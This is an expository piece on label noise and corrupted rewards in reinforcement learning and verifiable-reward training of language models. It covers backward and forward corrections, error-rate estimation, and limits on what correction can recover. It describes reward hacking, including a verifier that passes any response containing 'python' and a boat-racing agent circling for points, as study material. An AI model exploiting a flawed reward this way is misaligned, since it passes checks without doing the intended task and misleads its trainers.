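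*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

| Label noise | What the chance of an error depends on | Counterpart in reward corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing | Flipping single rewards at one rate, so that a = b |
| Class-conditional | The true label | Random errors with separate rates a and b |
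| Instance-dependent | The true label and the example itself | Wrong answer keys, weak unit tests, rewards for a word such as "python" |

Most of the theory covers symmetric and class-conditional noise, but Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* and concluded that the noise in real-world data sets is unlikely to be class-conditional.

Theories of instance-dependent noise need extra conditions. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1 for every example, not just on average. For rewards, J must therefore be positive for every question and every kind of response. A wrong answer key violates this condition. The verifier that passes any response containing "python" also violates it, because J is 0 among those responses.

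### The backward correction

Suppose a trainer knows a and b and wants a corrected reward that equals the clean reward on average. Let x₁ be the corrected value when the verifier gives 1, and x₀ the value when it gives 0. A correct response passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the two values must satisfy

(1 − b) x₁ + b x₀ = 1

a x₁ + (1 − a) x₀ = 0

The solution is x₁ = (1 − a)/J and x₀ = −a/J, or in one formula:

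corrected reward = (r − a) / J

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.143, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1 for correct responses and 0.2 × 1.143 − 0.8 × 0.286 = 0 for wrong ones.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved the general version in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It applies to any bounded loss, where a loss is the measure of error that a classifier learns to minimize. Later papers call it the backward correction because it works back from the noisy label to the true one.

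The correction removes the bias but increases the variance of the rewards. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance, and dividing by J multiplies it by 1/J². The table shows the effect for symmetric flips.

| Flip rate | J | A reward of 1 becomes | A reward of 0 becomes | Variance for one response | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 14 |
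| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 131 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 600 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |

*Calculated from the formula. With clean rewards, the variance for a given response is zero.*

Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee for classifiers weakens in the same way. Their bound on the extra error grows as 1/J and, for simple classifiers, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping the bound constant takes 1/J² times as many examples.

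Symmetric noise may not need any correction. If an example is truly positive with probability η, its noisy label is positive with probability a + J × η. The best classifier labels an example positive when η exceeds 1/2, which happens when the noisy probability exceeds (1 + a − b)/2. This threshold is 0.55 for a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, but 1/2 whenever a equals b. Given enough data, a flexible classifier trained on labels with symmetric noise below 50% therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels. This is the classification counterpart of the "rate, not fate" claim by Rad and colleagues. The result requires a flexible classifier, because even mild symmetric noise can reduce some linear classifiers to little better than guessing.

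### The forward correction

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) compares the backward correction with a forward correction, which leaves the labels unchanged and applies the noise to the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gives an example a probability p of being positive, the forward correction converts p to a + J × p, the predicted probability of a positive noisy label, and scores that against the observed label.

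With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a classifier that is 90% sure an example is positive predicts a positive noisy label with probability 0.83. The losses below are the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed label.

| Observed label | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.11 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Negative | 2.30 | 2.93 | 1.77 |

As the classifier approaches certainty, the backward loss falls without limit for a positive label and rises without limit for a negative one. These extremes balance on average but can destabilize training on a finite sample. The forward loss for a negative label never exceeds 2.30, the negative logarithm of b. However, the forward correction has a weaker guarantee, ensuring only that the best classifier under noisy labels is also the best under clean ones, whereas the backward correction gives the right average loss for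 every classifier.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on image data, changing 60% of the labels in chosen classes to a similar class.

| Data set | No correction | Backward, true rates | Forward, true rates | Backward, estimated rates | Forward, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 57.6% | 75.2% | 84.5% | 66.7% | 74.8% |
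| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 18.5% | 15.9% |

With the true rates, the forward correction almost matched training on clean labels, which gave 97.9%, 87.8% and 68.5%. In the MNIST test, the labels for the digits 5 and 6 were swapped 60% of the time, so J was −0.2. The backward formula also works when J is negative, because dividing by a negative number reverses a misleading reward. If the trainer knows the rates, the labels are useless only when J = 0.

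Even a corrected classifier can memorize wrong labels. An annotator usually labels each example only once, so the classifier sees the same wrong label on every pass, even when the errors are random. *Label Noise* (2023) addresses this by setting a floor on the training loss. With 20% symmetric flips, a perfect classifier that has memorized nothing has an average forward loss of about 0.50, so a lower training loss suggests memorization.

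### Estimating the error rates

Patrini and colleagues' results show a large gap between true and estimated rates, so estimation is the weak point of both corrections. Their method uses the formula a + J × η for the probability that a noisy label is positive. If an example is certainly positive, η = 1 and this probability is 1 − b. If it is certainly negative, η = 0 and the probability is a. The trainer therefore fits a classifier to the noisy labels and takes its lowest prediction as a and its highest as 1 − b. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, then a is 0.2 and b is 0.1.

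The method fails if the data contain no such clear-cut examples, which later papers call anchor points. Suppose the clearest examples are truly positive with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the predictions range from 0.27 to 0.76, and the trainer concludes that a is 0.27, b is 0.24 and J is 0.49 instead of 0.7. More data won't correct these estimates, as *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) points out. Both sets of rates fit the noisy labels equally well, and *Dual T* (2020) notes that the rates cannot be identified from noisy data without some knowledge of the clean labels.

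Error rates can also be estimated from how often labels for the same example agree. Two labels that err independently at a symmetric rate of 20% disagree 32% of the time. Most data sets have only one label per example. *Beyond Images* (2022) describes a method that instead uses the labels of an example's nearest neighbors, assuming that they belong to the same true class. If there are separate rates a and b and the share of positive examples is also unknown, the labels of an example and its two nearest neighbors are enough to determine all three.

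A trainer could apply this idea to a language-model judge by asking it for several verdicts on the same response, but the verdicts would probably share mistakes. A deterministic verifier returns the same result every time, so repeating its check adds no information.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known noise rates a bottleneck and proposes a loss that doesn't require them. GRPO already does part of this by subtracting the group mean, which removes a. It also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform rescaling, so replacing r with (r − a)/J leaves its advantages unchanged when J is positive.

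### From labels to rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2018) brought the backward correction into reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. They use a confusion matrix C, which lists the probability of each observed reward given each true reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, its rows are (1 − a, a) and (b, 1 − b), and its determinant is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = J. The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the possible reward values. With these two values, this gives (r − a)/J. The method also handles more than two values, such as the −1, 0 and 1 used in Atari games.

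Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still finds the best policy with corrected rewards. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows as 1/J², consistent with the variance calculation above.

They tested the correction on CartPole, a game that gives +1 for every step a pole stays upright, up to 200. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At an error rate of 70%, the average reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an agent maximizes the noisy reward by dropping the pole immediately. Five algorithms scored between 12 and 57 with the noisy rewards and between 87 and 195 with the corrected ones.

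On five Atari games, correcting rewards with known noise rates raised PPO's average score by 70% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 120% at 0.3. At the lower level, the score on Carnival tripled, but the score on Alien fell slightly. Each setting had only three training runs.

The CartPole result overstates what the correction could do for a language model. In CartPole, the agent collects a reward at every step, so a constant error per step changes how much it gains by prolonging an episode. In verifiable-reward training, each response gets a single reward whatever its length, and subtracting the group mean removes a constant error.

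Wang and colleagues also estimated the confusion matrix during training. For each combination of situation and action, they took the most common observed reward as the true one and counted how often the others appeared. This requires many visits to the same combination, and a language model rarely writes the same long response twice. It also requires the true reward to be the most common one, so it is hard to see how the method could work at an error rate of 70%. Yet at that rate it scored nearly as well as when the error rates were known.

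### Corruption that no algorithm can undo

Wang and colleagues assume that errors are random and follow fixed probabilities. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, the error depends on the agent's state and can be the same every time the agent visits that state. One of their examples is a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

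"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that without any assumption about the errors, no agent can guarantee good results. Suppose a verifier always passes answer A and always fails answer B. The verifier could be right, or B could be the right answer and the verifier could be reversing every reward. The agent sees identical rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it earns in one case, the less it earns in the other. In the worst case, any agent loses at least half as much true reward as the worst possible agent.

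Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, guaranteeing that many states have high true rewards, and letting the agent move freely. Even so, they constructed cases in which two idealized agents lost nearly all the available reward, including one that treated observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. With 100 possibly corrupt states, the loss per step approaches 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, because the agent settles on a state that looks best and cannot find out that its reward is false.

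This doesn't contradict the results for random noise, which assume that J is positive. That assumption rules out the second world in the example.

Everitt and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so nothing contradicts a falsely high reward. Their remedy is to get feedback about a state from other sources. If at most q sources are corrupt, the majority among more than 2q sources is always right, so three sources are enough when one is corrupt. A single source known to be reliable is also enough. Majority voting among verifiers would require them to fail on different responses. Three language-model judges that all accept the same empty answer would not help. The runs in which a correct verifier replaced the faulty one on every second step relied on a reliable source, and they avoided collapse.

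### Training data that the model writes itself

In verifiable-reward training, the model writes the examples it learns from, and an undeserved reward makes similar responses more frequent. The error rates needed to correct for wrong rewards can therefore change during training. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, so a wrong label doesn't make its example more common.

The "python" verifier shows why a correction based on average rates can't prevent this. At the start, a is 0.01 and b is 0, so the backward correction leaves a reward of 1 unchanged and lowers a reward of 0 to about −0.01. Wrong responses that contain the word therefore still earn full reward. Once every response contains the word, J is 0 and the correction is undefined, so measuring the rates again would reveal the problem but not solve it.

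This feedback doesn't always make errors grow, as the runs with weak unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* showed. When errors are random, the feedback even helps, because rewards become more accurate as the model improves, whereas a data set with 40% wrong labels keeps those labels throughout training.

Another difference is that a correct label in classification gives the right class even if the classifier would never have guessed it, whereas a verifier can only reward a correct answer that the model has already written. Correcting for noisy rewards therefore doesn't help on a question that the model never answers correctly.
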